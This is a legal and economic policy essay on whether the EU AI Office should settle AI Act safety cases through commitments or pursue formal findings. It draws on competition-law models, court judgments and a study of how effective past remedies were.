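In this example, whose figures are again illustrative, a practice does either minor harm of 20 units or major harm of 100. The regulator has a 60% chance of proving its case. If it does, the company must pay a fine of 50 and remedy the harm, at a cost of one unit for each unit of harm. The proceedings cost the company another 10 in legal fees and bad publicity, whatever the outcome. A company that does minor harm expects a formal case to cost it 12 for the remedy, 30 for the fine and 10 for the proceedings, so it will accept commitments that cost up to 52. A company that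 does major harm expects a formal case to cost 100.

To get every company to settle, the regulator can ask for at most 52, only about half of what the serious cases need. Gautier and Petit call this a "race to the bottom". They see signs of it in the Rambus case, where the Commission capped the company's patent royalties at 1.5% for future standards. There is evidence that many of Rambus's rates were already below that.

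The regulator could instead demand commitments worth 100 and bring a formal case against any company that refuses. Companies that do major harm would accept. But a refusal would show that the harm is only 20, and a 60% chance of removing it is worth 12. If a formal case costs the regulator more than 12, it would do better not to bring one. Companies know this, so the threat no longer works on any of them. The threat is even weaker when the practice might be beneficial, because a refusal could then suggest that the regulator should leave the company alone.

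Gautier and Petit conclude that routine settlement works well when the regulator has a good idea of the harm. Otherwise, they advise the regulator to demand strong commitments if it has a good chance of proving its case, and to rely on formal findings if its chance is poor. The regulator will lose many of these weaker cases, but companies that do not fear a formal finding will offer weak commitments, and it can be better to get a proper remedy in some cases than to accept a poor one in all of them.

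Two April 2014 decisions on phone patents partly fit the model. Samsung settled and accepted a detailed licensing procedure, while Motorola received a formal finding and an order to stop, but no fine. Samsung could see from Motorola's case that the Commission was willing to go to a formal finding, and it gave up more than Motorola did. Yet Gautier and Petit judge that the Commission's chances of proving these cases were low, and under their model it should not take this approach when its chances are low. They also call their sorting of cases crude, and the two companies may differ in many other ways.

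Polo and Rey are more pessimistic about commitments, mainly because in their model the company writes the offer. If a practice is known to do 100 units of harm, and an investigation would cost 20 and have a 60% chance of finding the evidence, investigating is worth 40 to the regulator, so it should accept any offer that removes at least 40% of the harm. The company offers exactly 40%, although it would have given up more to avoid a fine.

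In the full model, the regulator does not know whether the practice is harmful. If the practice is probably harmful, allowing commitments makes things worse, because the regulator investigates less, more companies adopt the practice, and in a larger share of cases it is harmful. If the practice is probably beneficial, the regulator does nothing with or without commitments. Between these two cases, commitments sometimes help, because the regulator would seldom have investigated anyway. Polo and Rey conclude that regulators should not offer commitments for practices that are likely to be harmful.

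That conclusion may be too strong for the EU. Polo and Rey do not model time explicitly, so their analysis largely leaves out the main practical argument for commitments, that they work sooner. Their model also gives the company most of the bargaining power. *Commitment Decisions in EU Competition Enforcement* (Stones, 2019) describes almost the opposite problem, in which the Commission can obtain remedies that have little to do with its original concerns. A regulator that can credibly reject an offer will get more than 40%.

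The AI Act may leave the AI Office in a weaker position. An offer under Article 93(3) only has to mitigate a systemic risk. An offer that removed 40% of the risk would presumably meet that test. The Commission can still refuse it, but the Act sets no clear standard for refusing.

### Has the Commission settled too often?

The models bear on an old complaint that the European Commission overuses commitments in competition cases. In *Ten Years of Commitment Decisions Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003* (2015), Wils reported that commitments made up more than half of the Commission's formal decisions outside cartels in the first ten years. Wils noted that several commentators feared overuse and asked how far they were right.

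Part of the complaint about settlements is that precedents are lost. Mariniello's policy brief for Bruegel called for more precedents, especially in digital markets. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in 2015 that it was "very important not to make a habit out of settlement", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Has the Commission kicked its addiction to commitments decisions?*.

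Wils's paper seems to have been more cautious than its subtitle, "Too Much of a Good Thing?", suggests. *On Wouter Wils's last paper* (2015), a post by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on the blog Chillin'Competition, praises the paper for correcting common views about commitments and for reminding readers to be careful with data. Ibáñez Colomo adds that before 2004 the Commission settled cases informally and granted exemptions that worked much like commitments. A high share of commitment decisions may therefore show only that an existing practice was formalised. Stones accepts this history but still sees a clear preference for commitments after 2004.

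Supporters of commitments reply that settling saves resources. Wils's earlier article, *The Use of Settlements in Public Antitrust Enforcement* (2008), credits settlements with quicker results and lower costs for the authority. If a settled case takes half the staff time of a formal finding, the regulator can handle twice as many cases, and each may end some harm.

However, bringing more cases does not necessarily deter more companies. In the model by Choné and colleagues, the chance of detection is fixed, so the regulator cannot use what it saves to catch more companies. Even if it could, the threshold for staying honest would still be zero as long as every company could settle, because a company that was caught would only have to stop. The extra cases would end more harm but would not deter companies from trying the practice.

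The money a regulator saves by settling can also lead it to accept weaker commitments. If the investigation in Polo and Rey's model costs 30 instead of 20, the regulator will accept an offer that removes only 30% of the harm. The company in effect keeps the regulator's savings. Polo and Rey therefore propose that regulators judge an offer only by whether it remedies the harm, and ignore their own savings. Regulators would still save money whenever they accepted an offer.

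Commitments may save less than supporters hope, since Stones finds little evidence that commitment cases are much faster on average. Counting only the savings also ignores the value of a ruling to people outside the case. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2020), in *Litigation and the Informational Value of Precedent*, include this value in a model of commitments and find that authorities undervalue precedent if penalties are high enough.

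Counting decisions therefore cannot show whether the Commission overused commitments. That would require knowing how companies would have behaved if they had expected a fine, which nobody observed.

### Changing the assumptions to fit frontier AI

Competition economists built these models for practices such as refusing to supply a rival, where the harm is mostly financial and stops when the practice stops. Frontier AI differs in several ways, not all of which count against settlement.

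In the ten-company example with three offenders under formal findings, settlement has the lower total, at 120 units against 150. If every remedy later becomes outdated and each offender does another 10 units of harm, both totals rise to 180, erasing settlement's advantage. Commitment drift does more harm under settlement, even when both kinds of remedy become outdated equally, because more companies have broken the law and need a lasting remedy.

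A formal finding also brings a fine for past conduct, and the fine is still useful after the product has changed. A commitment is useful only for future conduct. But an order that arrives after the developer has withdrawn the model may achieve nothing beyond the fine, whereas an early commitment would have had some effect while the model was in use.

The comparison between settlement and formal findings depends on when the harm happens. Suppose a developer skips a security measure and thieves copy the model's weights in the first week. Neither a settlement nor a formal finding can get the weights back, so only deterrence helps. If each offender does 50 units of harm before the regulator can act, six offenders under settlement do 300 units in total. Formal findings reduce the total to 150, even though three developers still offend.

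If the danger instead grows with every week that a model is in use, speed matters more. Raising the harm per company under formal findings from 50 to 80 units, while leaving the settlement figure at 20, means that settlement results in half as much total harm, 120 units against 240. The credibility problem also gets worse, because a regulator that faces growing harm will find it even harder to reject an offer. Choné and colleagues find something similar for predatory pricing, where the harm increases once rivals have left the market.

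None of the three models includes interim measures. If the AI Office could block a dangerous practice quickly and still go on to a formal finding, it would not have to choose between speed and deterrence. In the example, three offenders that each did 20 units of harm would do only 60 in total. Whether the AI Office can do this depends on its interim powers, whose legal basis is disputed.

Gautier and Petit argue that a regulator knowing much less than the company counts against routine settlement. With no court rulings on the AI Act's safety duties, the Commission's chance of proving a breach may also be low, which in their model favours formal findings. They describe a similar pattern in cases against telecoms companies accused of squeezing rivals between high wholesale prices and low retail prices. The Commission brought three formal cases while the legal theory was uncertain. The Court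 of Justice accepted the theory in 2010, and the model predicts that later cases will end in commitments. The AI Office could likewise prove a few cases before it starts to settle.

But that advice assumes that a formal case reveals the true harm. An AI evaluation may miss it, for example if the dangerous ability appears only when users combine the model with other tools. The regulator would then pay for a long case and still not know what remedy to order. In Polo and Rey's model, commitments are also weak when a case is expensive and unlikely to find evidence, so not knowing the harm makes both settling and proving a breach work less well.

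The models do not cover cases where the company, like the regulator, is ignorant of the harm. Gautier and Petit assume that the company knows how much harm it does, and Polo and Rey assume that it knows whether the practice is harmful. A frontier developer may not know what its model can do. If so, the regulator learns little from whether the developer accepts or rejects a demanding remedy, and the case for testing companies with strong demands is much weaker. Commitments to investigate the risk and share the results might then be more valuable than a promise of a particular fix, but none of the models includes the value of information that a settlement produces later.

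With only a handful of developers, one company's decision can change which approach leads to less harm. If three of five companies break the law when settlement is available, they do 60 units of harm in total. Formal findings are better if only one company would still offend, causing 50 units of harm, and worse if two would, causing 100. An average drawn from hundreds of competition cases may therefore be a poor guide to how a few AI developers will react.

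Repeated dealings could help the AI Office solve the credibility problem. All three models describe a single case, so they leave out how the regulator's decision affects later companies. In reality, a developer that sees the AI Office reject a rival's weak offer will expect to have to offer more, while a soft first deal could lead the next developer to offer less. Formal findings have a further advantage if the same companies keep returning, at least in competition law, where an earlier infringement can increase a later fine.

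The regulator may also be more willing to accept poor offers if it values good relations with companies it will deal with again, especially if it relies on them for voluntary information. The models leave this out, along with the race between developers. If one company saves three months by skipping a safety test, its rivals may feel pressure to skip theirs. A fine that deters the first company might then prevent several breaches, while a quick settlement might end the first breach before the others begin.

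Choné and colleagues favour settlement when the most profitable practices are also the most harmful. That may hold for frontier AI, since the most capable models could bring both the largest revenues and the largest risks. The prospect of settlement would then tempt companies with less capable models to breach their duties, so the loss of deterrence would matter less. But a developer might gain almost nothing by leaving out one security check and still lose control of a dangerous model. For duties where a breach saves little but could cause great harm, their analysis supports formal findings.

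The AI Act's maximum fine is lower than competition law's, so formal findings deter companies less and the Commission may lose less deterrence by settling. The lower maximum also weakens the Commission's bargaining position. In Gautier and Petit's model, reducing the fine from 50 to 25 lowers the most that every company will accept in a settlement from 52 to about 37.

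## What court judgments show about precedent and the rights of others

A formal finding can affect people who had no part in the case. Victims can rely on it when they claim damages. If the company appeals, judges check the facts, and the Court of Justice may give a ruling on what the law means that every court in the EU must follow. A commitment decision has much less effect beyond the case, although the courts have given it more legal weight than one might expect, since it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law.

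Two Spanish disputes illustrate the difference. Both concerned contracts that required petrol stations to buy all their fuel from the oil company Repsol. In one, a competition authority had already made a formal finding. *No binding effect of NCA decisions* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) explains that the Court of Justice held that national courts must accept a national authority's finding as sufficient proof of an infringement if it covers the same facts as the lawsuit, which shifts the burden of proof to the company. An EU directive on damages claims, which was too recent to apply to this case, gives such findings even more weight. In the other dispute, *Gasorba*, the people suing Repsol had only a commitment decision to rely on.

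### National courts can still find a breach

The contract in *Gasorba* tied a service station to Repsol for 25 years and let Repsol set maximum retail prices. The Commission was concerned that such long contracts kept rival suppliers out of the Spanish market. In 2006 it accepted Repsol's commitment to let stations leave their long-term contracts if they paid compensation, and to sign no similar contracts in future. From 2008 the station's tenants asked the Spanish courts to declare the contract void, and Spain's Supreme Court eventually asked the Court of Justice whether the commitment decision prevented national courts from doing so.

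In November 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that national courts may still examine agreements covered by a commitment decision and declare them invalid, according to Alija's *Effects of a Commitment Decision Adopted by the Commission*. The Commission had made a "mere preliminary assessment", in the words that MLGTS, a Portuguese law firm, quotes from the judgment, and this could not certify that the agreements were lawful. But national courts must treat the assessment as an indication that the agreement restricts competition, and possibly as prima facie evidence.

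The tenants won in February 2018. Van Bael & Bellis' *Spanish Supreme Court Voids Exclusive-Supply Agreement* (2018) reports that the Supreme Court voided the contract because the exclusivity lasted too long, and used the Commission's assessment as evidence. So the commitment decision helped the tenants in court, but they still had to prove the breach themselves, and the litigation took ten years.

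The legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo thought the ruling was obvious. In Chillin'Competition's *On Case C‑547/16, Gasorba and others v Repsol* (2017), he writes that people often mistake commitment decisions for statements of the law, when they only express the Commission's discretion over which cases to pursue. On this view, a company can learn from a rival's settlement what worried the Commission, but not what is illegal.

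### How lightly the courts review commitments

The Court of Justice set the standard for reviewing commitments in a case about diamonds, summarised in its press release *Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010). De Beers and Alrosa were the largest and second-largest producers of rough diamonds. In 2002 they notified the Commission of a five-year agreement under which Alrosa would sell De Beers $800 million of diamonds a year. The Commission objected, and the two companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million by 2010, which the Commission did not accept. De Beers alone then offered to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009, and the Commission made that offer binding within a month.

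Alrosa challenged the decision, and in 2007 the General Court annulled it. A complete ban was manifestly disproportionate, in its view, because milder solutions existed. The Court of Justice reversed this in 2010. Its own summary of the judgment, in the Court of Justice's *European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010), sets out the reasoning:

- Under Article 7, a remedy has to be proportionate to an infringement that the Commission has proved. Under Article 9 there is no proven infringement to measure the remedy against.
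- The Commission therefore only has to check that the commitments address its concerns, and that the company has not offered something less onerous that would also do so. It need not look for milder solutions itself.
- A company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may go further than a formal finding could.
- Judges may intervene only if the Commission's assessment is manifestly wrong.

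The third step works well for De Beers, which chose to make the offer, but less well for Alrosa, which lost its biggest competitor as a customer without having agreed to anything. The Court said that the Commission must consider third parties' interests, but Alrosa had only the limited procedural rights of an interested outsider, and it lost the case.

Several scholars criticised the judgment. Wagner-von Papp, in *Best and even better practices in commitment procedures after Alrosa* (2012), observes that the Court largely dropped proportionality review because companies offer commitments voluntarily. The General Court had wanted a nearly full review because the Commission makes the commitments binding by its own decision. Cengiz (2011) argues that the new standard does too little to prevent a misuse of powers. Cavicchi concludes that protection now depends more on the Commission's self-restraint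 than on the courts.

The AI Act does not specify how strictly judges should review commitments, but judges would probably start from *Alrosa*. Courts also tend to defer on technical questions of the kind the AI Office would be deciding. So a developer that offered too much in a panic would have little chance of undoing its commitments later.

### Commitments that override someone else's contract

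Ten years after *Alrosa*, the Court of Justice set a limit on the commitments the Commission can accept. The American film studio Paramount had sold exclusive pay-TV rights for France to the broadcaster Canal+, under a contract in force since January 2014. Paramount's licences contained clauses that stopped broadcasters from serving viewers in other countries. The Commission suspected that these clauses divided the EU's single market, and it told Canal+ in December 2015 that it intended to fine the studios and the British broadcaster Sky. In July 2016 it instead accepted a commitment from Paramount to stop honouring or enforcing the clauses for five years, which was in effect a promise to break part of Paramount's contract with Canal+. Paramount notified Canal+ of the commitment a month later.

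The General Court accepted this because Canal+ could still sue Paramount in a national court. The Court of Justice disagreed. Its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 9 December 2020* (2020) explains why such a lawsuit could not have succeeded. Under Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003, national courts may not issue rulings that conflict with a Commission decision, so they could not have ordered Paramount to break its commitments. They also could not have declared the clauses lawful while the Commission might still reopen the case and find an infringement. The Commission therefore had to protect Canal+'s rights itself when it accepted the commitments. The Court concluded that the Commission had made those rights meaningless, and annulled its decision.

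Alrosa was in a weaker position than Canal+ because its agreement with De Beers could not take effect until the Commission cleared it, while Canal+ had an unconditional contract that was already in force.

The annulment of the Commission's decision accepting Paramount's commitments was the first final annulment of a commitment decision under Regulation 1/2003, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Canal+ (C-132/19 P)*. But less than eight months of Paramount's five-year commitment remained. The law firm Wiggin notes that the annulment did not cover similar commitments that Sky and the other studios had given in 2019. After almost seven years of investigation and litigation, it was still unsettled whether such clauses break competition law, according to Bristows' *CJEU annuls Commission decision accepting Paramount commitments*.

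Under *Gasorba* and *Canal+* together, a national court can rule after a commitment decision that the practice was illegal, but it cannot rule that the practice was legal, at least as long as the Commission could reopen the case. A company that believes it did nothing wrong but settles because it is tired of fighting therefore cannot prove in a national court that it acted legally. Other companies lose a ruling from which they might have learned that the practice was safe.

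*Canal+* could matter for AI because thousands of companies build products on frontier models. Suppose a developer commits to stop letting customers retrain its model, since retraining can remove safeguards. A customer whose existing contract guarantees this service could argue that the Commission, by accepting the commitment, had made the customer's rights meaningless. The argument would not depend on competition law, because the Court relied on proportionality, which applies to every act of the EU institutions. If the risk was serious, the Commission would have a stronger defence than it had in 2020. Giving customers time to adjust, or obtaining their agreement first, would be safer still.

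### Rivals and complainants

Canal+ won because it had a contract. Outsiders who simply think that the commitments are too weak have done much worse.

Thomson Reuters sells live financial data and identifies each security with a short code. Banks had built these codes into their software but were not allowed to use them to retrieve data from other suppliers, so switching supplier meant rewriting the software. In 2012, after two market tests and three versions of the offer, the Commission accepted the company's commitment to license the codes. Licences were available to customers and to independent developers building tables to translate the codes into another supplier's, but not to rival suppliers. One rival, Morningstar, went to court, arguing that customers would rarely switch unless rivals could offer them a complete service.

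In *Morningstar v Commission* (2016), the General Court first held that Morningstar could sue, because it had taken an active part in the procedure and was competing with a dominant company in a market with few suppliers. Competition Policy International's *Morningstar v Commission* stresses that participation alone would not have been enough.

Morningstar then lost on every point. The judges held that the Commission could accept these commitments if it could reasonably conclude that they met its concerns, even if others might have been better for competition. Morningstar also said that, to its knowledge, no customer had switched. That was weak evidence, since the licences had been available for only about eight months when it sued, but the judges rejected the argument on principle because they had to assess the Commission's forecast as of the day it was made, whatever happened afterwards.

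An outsider therefore cannot use an appeal to attack commitments that looked reasonable and then failed. The only remedy is to persuade the Commission to reopen the case. Stephen Kinsella, one of Morningstar's lawyers, complained in a comment on Ibáñez Colomo's post that commitment decisions seem harder to challenge than formal findings. He had just lost such a challenge, but the judgments support his view.

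The Polish gas company PGNiG also failed in its challenge to Gazprom's commitments. In 2015 the Commission had accused Gazprom of dividing up the gas markets of eight countries, charging unfair prices in five of them, and using its gas supplies to gain influence over pipelines, including the Polish section of the Yamal pipeline. Gazprom offered commitments on most of this but none on Yamal. The Commission accepted them in May 2018 and dropped the Yamal objections, explaining that Poland's energy regulator had since confirmed that an independent operator controlled investment in the pipeline.

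The General Court's *Polskie Górnictwo Naftowe i Gazownictwo v Commission* (2022), a press release, summarises the first judgment. Commitments do not have to address every objection the Commission raised, but here the Commission had to justify leaving one out, and it had done so. PGNiG had also made a formal complaint about Gazprom, which the Commission handled in a separate procedure. The judges held that PGNiG was still entitled to see a non-confidential version of the objections and to comment on them in the commitment procedure. The Commission had been ambiguous about this, but not enough to deprive PGNiG of its rights. In a parallel case decided the same day, PGNiG did succeed in overturning the rejection of its complaint.

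PGNiG's successor, Orlen, lost again on appeal, and the Court of Justice moved the law further in the Commission's favour. In *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 26 September 2024* (2024), it held that the Commission does not have to explain to the company or anyone else why it has dropped an objection. The Court also accepted that the Commission has "a certain margin for error", provided the error is not manifest.

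Two other parts of the judgment are more helpful to a regulator worried about drift. The Court allowed judges to interpret a commitment's text in light of the reasons the Commission gave for accepting it. In the earlier example, a developer promises to test "every new model" and then releases only updates. That evasion would be harder if the decision accepting the promise explained that the tests exist to catch new dangerous abilities. The Court also stated that commitments make sense only while the circumstances behind them have not substantially changed. If they have, the Commission needs to reopen the case and adjust the commitments.

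PGNiG's challenge took almost six years. In that time Gazprom stopped delivering gas to Poland and the supply contract ended, so the final judgment could matter only for compensation and for other disputes between the two companies. Gazprom pointed out that an annulment would not have guaranteed better commitments, since Gazprom might not have offered any.

Outsiders would probably find it even harder to challenge a commitment decision under the AI Act. A rival developer could rely on *Morningstar*, because the market has few competitors, but it may not want stricter rules for a duty it must also meet. Independent researchers have no market position to lose, and without a market test or publication they may not hear of the decision. Member states can sue without meeting these conditions, so a government may be the most likely challenger.

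### Two views of government by settlement

Stones thinks these weaknesses threaten the rule of law, by which he means that companies can know the rules in advance, that the rules apply equally to everyone, and that courts closely monitor how officials apply them. Commitments let the Commission act "beyond the law", against conduct that no court has declared illegal, and "below the law", without meeting the demanding tests that courts have set for banning certain practices.

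Stones's first example is Rambus, which the Commission suspected of hiding the fact that an industry standard for memory chips used its patents, so that it could later charge manufacturers high royalties. He thinks the Commission's aim was commendable but finds no basis for the case in existing EU competition law. According to Wolters Kluwer, the chipmaker Hynix challenged the decision to make a deal with Rambus, arguing that the Commission should have pursued a formal finding, but withdrew after reaching a private settlement. This ended the only review of the deal before the courts could rule.

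Dunne (2014) is less severe in *Commitment decisions in EU competition law*, arguing that commitments have turned competition enforcement into something like regulation. The Commission gains flexibility and a wider choice of remedies, so it can fix market problems and close cases more effectively. But the commitment procedure lacks the safeguards of ordinary regulation. Dunne calls the implications "more mixed" and weighs the gain in effectiveness against concerns about legitimacy and long-term efficiency.

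Stones and Dunne disagree mainly about how much the effectiveness of commitments can excuse. Stones accepts that commitments are effective and often used for good ends, but argues that each one makes the law as a whole less certain. Dunne treats this as one drawback among several. The judgments support Stones's view that the courts exercise little control, though he does not mainly blame the courts. He sees the small number of cases that reach them as the bigger problem, and proposes that they automatically review every commitment decision.

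Automatic review would help less than it seems to. Under the *Alrosa* standard, judges would still ask only whether the Commission had made an obvious mistake, so they would review more settlements but rarely need to explain what the law requires. Automatic review could also leave each settlement in doubt for years, which would remove much of the reason to settle.

Dunne's argument may be more useful for AI than Stones's. Legislators designed the AI Act as regulation, so the objection that settlements would make it regulatory does not apply. The concern about missing safeguards still does, because Article 93(3) requires neither consultation nor publication. Stones's complaint about going beyond the law is hard to apply because it assumes a body of case law that shows where the law ends, and the early cases under the AI Act will not have one.

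### Is the precedent really lost?

Vestager warned against making a habit of settlement and added that the law needed precedents and that "only our judges and going to court can do that". A simple reply is that companies and their lawyers can read the Commission's published commitment decisions. Stones himself describes the decision on Amazon's e-book contracts as one of the most robustly argued of these, with a detailed account of how the contested clauses could harm competition.

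France went further in *Canal+*, arguing that a series of commitments from companies in the same industry can set a standard that national courts find hard to depart from. The pay-TV case offers some support because Sky and the other studios gave commitments three years after Paramount. But they were under the same investigation, so this hardly proves that settlements influence companies outside the case. The Spanish Supreme Court's use of the Repsol decision as evidence is a better example, but that case concerned Repsol's own contract.

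A commitment decision binds only the company that made the offer. Others cannot work out from its terms what the law requires of them, because the commitments may go further than the law does, after *Alrosa*, or fall short of it, if Polo and Rey are right about how companies bargain.

Appeals do little to fill the gap. Wolters Kluwer found only three challenges in roughly the first twelve years, including the one that Hynix withdrew. *Competition Litigation*, by the law firm Houthoff, describes *Canal+* as only the second such case to reach the Court of Justice, ten years after the first. When companies appealed, the courts ruled on the Commission's procedure and discretion, not on whether De Beers's purchases, Thomson Reuters's codes or Gazprom's prices had broken the law. Only the Spanish court in *Gasorba* ruled on the conduct itself, because private parties had sued.

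Formal findings are also imperfect precedents. Until a court confirms one, it contains only the Commission's reading of the law, which may have little basis in earlier cases. Stones describes the formal decision against Google over its shopping service as a "feast of economic analysis and famine of legal precedent". But a company that is fined has good reason to appeal, and judges then have to decide whether it broke the law, while a company that has settled has little reason to go to court.

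### What a first finding on AI safety would settle

No court has yet interpreted the AI Act's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Suppose a developer releases a model with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons, and outside testers get past it in 3 of 100 attempts. The AI Office considers the filter inadequate. The developer replies that no rival's filter does better, that most of the answers are available in textbooks, and that the filter worked well against every attack known at release.

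If the case ended in commitments, the developer might promise to bring the rate below 1 in 100 and repeat the tests every month. That could reduce the risk within weeks. Other developers, if they could read the decision, would learn that the AI Office accepted 1 in 100 from this company, but not whether 3 in 100 had been illegal or whether any of the developer's arguments was a valid defence.

A formal finding would have to address those arguments. It would establish whether a developer need only match its rivals or must do whatever is technically possible, whether information that people can find elsewhere counts towards the risk, and whether the duty continues as new attacks appear after release. These answers would apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those whose filters work differently. The figure of 3 in 100 would matter much less, since the next model may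 have other abilities and testers will use other methods.

A finding might also settle less than this, because a court could cancel the fine on the ground that the developer had not been negligent, without saying what adequate mitigation is. A finding would also help damages claimants less than in competition law, because Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act contain nothing like the rule in Regulation 1/2003 that stops national courts from contradicting the Commission. The Court of Justice developed that rule from general principles before legislators wrote it into the Regulation, so the Court might extend it to the AI Act, but a claimant could not count on this.

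### Whether an early precedent would last

One objection is that the precedent would be out of date before anyone could use it. If the Commission took two years to reach its decision and the appeals took as long as those over Gazprom, the final judgment would come about eight years after the case began. By then the filter would be obsolete. Developers might even have stopped using filters, and a judgment about how well filters must work would then have little practical use.

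A judgment can be useful long after its facts have become irrelevant. The Court of Justice's 2010 judgment in *Alrosa* concerned diamond sales planned in 2002. Judges applied the same test to financial data in 2016 and to gas in 2024. But *Alrosa* is about how courts review the Commission, and rules of that kind probably stay useful longer than rules about what makes a technology safe.

How long a safety precedent lasts would depend on how generally the judges word it. A ruling that "a developer must keep testing its safeguards against publicly known attacks" could still be appropriate after several generations of models. A ruling that "a filter that stops 99% of attacks is adequate" might be outdated within one generation, and a developer could then cite it to defend a filter too weak for a more capable model. A commitment with the same flaw would affect one company and might expire after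 a few years, whereas a mistaken ruling by the Court of Justice would apply to everyone until the Court or the legislators corrected it.

A general answer can come in other ways. Ireland's data protection regulator, for example, asked for a general opinion after settling with X over the training of the chatbot Grok. The Commission could publish guidelines alongside a settlement, though these would not bind the courts. A private lawsuit could bring a question to the Court of Justice, as in *Gasorba*, but nobody knows whether national courts will let private parties rely on the AI Act's safety duties.

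The type of dispute therefore matters when the AI Office chooses which cases to settle. A disagreement over how often a particular filter may fail will soon be obsolete, so settling it sacrifices little useful precedent. But every developer will face the question of whether the duty to reduce risk continues after a model's release, and will face it with every model. A commitment from one developer cannot resolve that question for the others.

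## What studies of past competition decisions found

In non-cartel cases, the European Commission has taken an average of 4.1 years to reach a commitment decision and 5.0 years to reach a formal finding. Companies mostly complied with the decisions, but fewer than half of the remedies that researchers later examined closely were fully effective. The samples are small, and easier cases may be more likely to settle, so the figures do not prove that either tool caused these results.

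Most of the evidence on whether remedies worked comes from *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, a 2025 study for the Commission. A consortium led by the law firm Grimaldi Alliance and the economic consultancy NERA built a dataset of all the Commission's non-cartel decisions over two decades, then examined 12 cases in depth.

### How often the Commission used each tool

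The consortium counted 108 decisions from January 2003 to December 2022: 57 formal findings and 51 commitment decisions. In *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*, Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024) started their count in May 2004, when Regulation 1/2003 began to apply. Without cartel decisions, their figures come to 51 formal findings and 52 commitment decisions. The consortium's total is higher mainly because it includes a few decisions under the older rules, such as the 2004 decision against Microsoft.

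The split between commitment decisions and formal findings is close to even on either count. Wils had found that commitments made up more than half of the decisions outside cartels in the first ten years, so the Commission does not seem to have moved further towards settlement since then. It settled more often in cases about abuse of dominance, with 26 commitment decisions and 18 formal findings, than in cases about agreements between companies, again excluding cartels, with 25 commitment decisions and 32 formal findings.

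Even counting cartel cases, the European Commission adopted only 225 antitrust decisions from May 2004 to August 2024, or about 11 a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

*How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, published by Wolters Kluwer, reports that about 80% of the 57 formal findings only ordered the company to stop. The other 12 also prescribed a specific remedy, which was structural in only one case. Every commitment decision contains specific promises by its nature. Of the 51 commitment decisions, six were structural, all in energy markets, and seven combined promises about behaviour with structural elements, such as giving up airport slots. The other 38 were purely behavioural.

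The consortium's in-depth evaluation did not cover any of the orders that only told companies to stop. It therefore compared commitments with an unusual kind of formal finding, and its results do not show how well the usual kind works.

### Twelve cases in detail

The consortium also excluded decisions that were still under appeal or that the courts had annulled. That left seven formal findings and 49 commitment decisions, from which it chose five findings and seven commitment decisions. It looked for important cases, judging importance partly by a decision's length and how often people had downloaded it. Three formal findings against Google were excluded because of pending appeals, although they would have been among the closest parallels to a case against a frontier AI developer.

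*Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) gives results for 13 remedies, two of them from the Microsoft case. For each remedy, the researchers assessed whether the company did what the decision required (implementation) and whether the remedy achieved the Commission's stated objective (effectiveness). They used documents and 60 oral or written interviews with Commission officials, the companies concerned, monitoring trustees and other firms in the market.

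| Case | Year | Tool | Remedy | Implementation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (media player) | 2004 | Formal finding | Offer Windows without the media player | Full | None |
| Microsoft (technical information) | 2004 | Formal finding | Give rivals access to technical information | Partial | Partial |
| Mastercard | 2007 | Formal finding | Limit the fees that banks charge each other on card payments | None | None |
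| Rambus | 2009 | Commitment | Cap patent royalties | Full | Partial |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia | 2010 | Commitment | Release airport slots | Partial | Partial |
| ENI (energy) | 2010 | Commitment | Sell assets | Full | Partial |
| E-books | 2012 | Commitment | Change contracts | Full | Partial |
| Deutsche Bahn (railways) | 2013 | Commitment | Give access to infrastructure and separate operations | Full | Full |
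| Motorola (phone patents) | 2014 | Formal finding | Remove contract clauses | Full | Full |
| ARA (waste collection) | 2016 | Formal finding | Sell part of the business or its assets | Full | Full |
| AB InBev (beer) | 2019 | Formal finding | Print labels in several languages | Full | Full |
| Broadcom (chips) | 2020 | Commitment | Remove contract clauses | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Aspen (medicines) | 2021 | Commitment | Cap prices | Full | Full |

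Leaving out Broadcom, companies fully implemented nine of the 12 remedies, but only five were fully effective. Microsoft, for example, offered a version of Windows without its media player, but at the same price as the full version, and hardly anyone bought it. Rambus capped its royalties, but prices fell less than expected because the market had already adapted to its pricing by the time the Commission acted (Ritz, Wünschmann and von Schreitter, *Fixing the fix?*, 2025). An AI developer could likewise run every safety test it had promised and still miss a dangerous ability because they were the wrong tests.

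The consortium concluded that remedies in formal findings had more implementation problems than commitments, and more severe ones. In the table, two of the six remedies in formal findings had implementation problems, compared with one of the six commitments that had a clear result. Three remedies in formal findings were fully effective, compared with two commitments, but both complete failures were also remedies in formal findings. A different result in a single case could erase the difference in implementation problems or the difference in fully effective remedies.

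Whether a remedy worked is much more closely related to the date of the decision than to whether the authority used commitments or a formal finding. None of the seven remedies from 2004 to 2012 was fully effective, while all five of those since 2013 with a clear result were. The two complete failures came from the two oldest decisions, both of which were formal findings.

The consortium attributes the better results of later remedies to the Commission having improved at designing them. That is plausible, but the later remedies have also had less time to go wrong, and some had simpler aims. If commitments tend to become less effective over time, older ones should look worse, as they do here. But that cannot explain every poor result, since the media-player remedy had little effect from the start.

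Some of the remedies in formal findings were also partly negotiated. ARA and AB InBev each admitted its infringement and proposed a remedy, and the Commission reduced their fines in return, which EU lawyers call "cooperation". These cases produced two of the three fully effective remedies in the formal findings, so the Commission can draw on a company's knowledge of its own business and still issue a formal finding.

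### Behavioural and structural remedies

The consortium found that purely behavioural remedies were less effective than those with a structural element. Of the eight behavioural remedies with a clear result, three were fully effective and two failed completely. Two of the four wholly or partly structural remedies were fully effective, and none failed completely. One of the two purely structural remedies, ENI's sale, was only partly effective, so Ritz and colleagues, who are competition lawyers, overstate the result when they write that structural remedies achieved their intended corrections.

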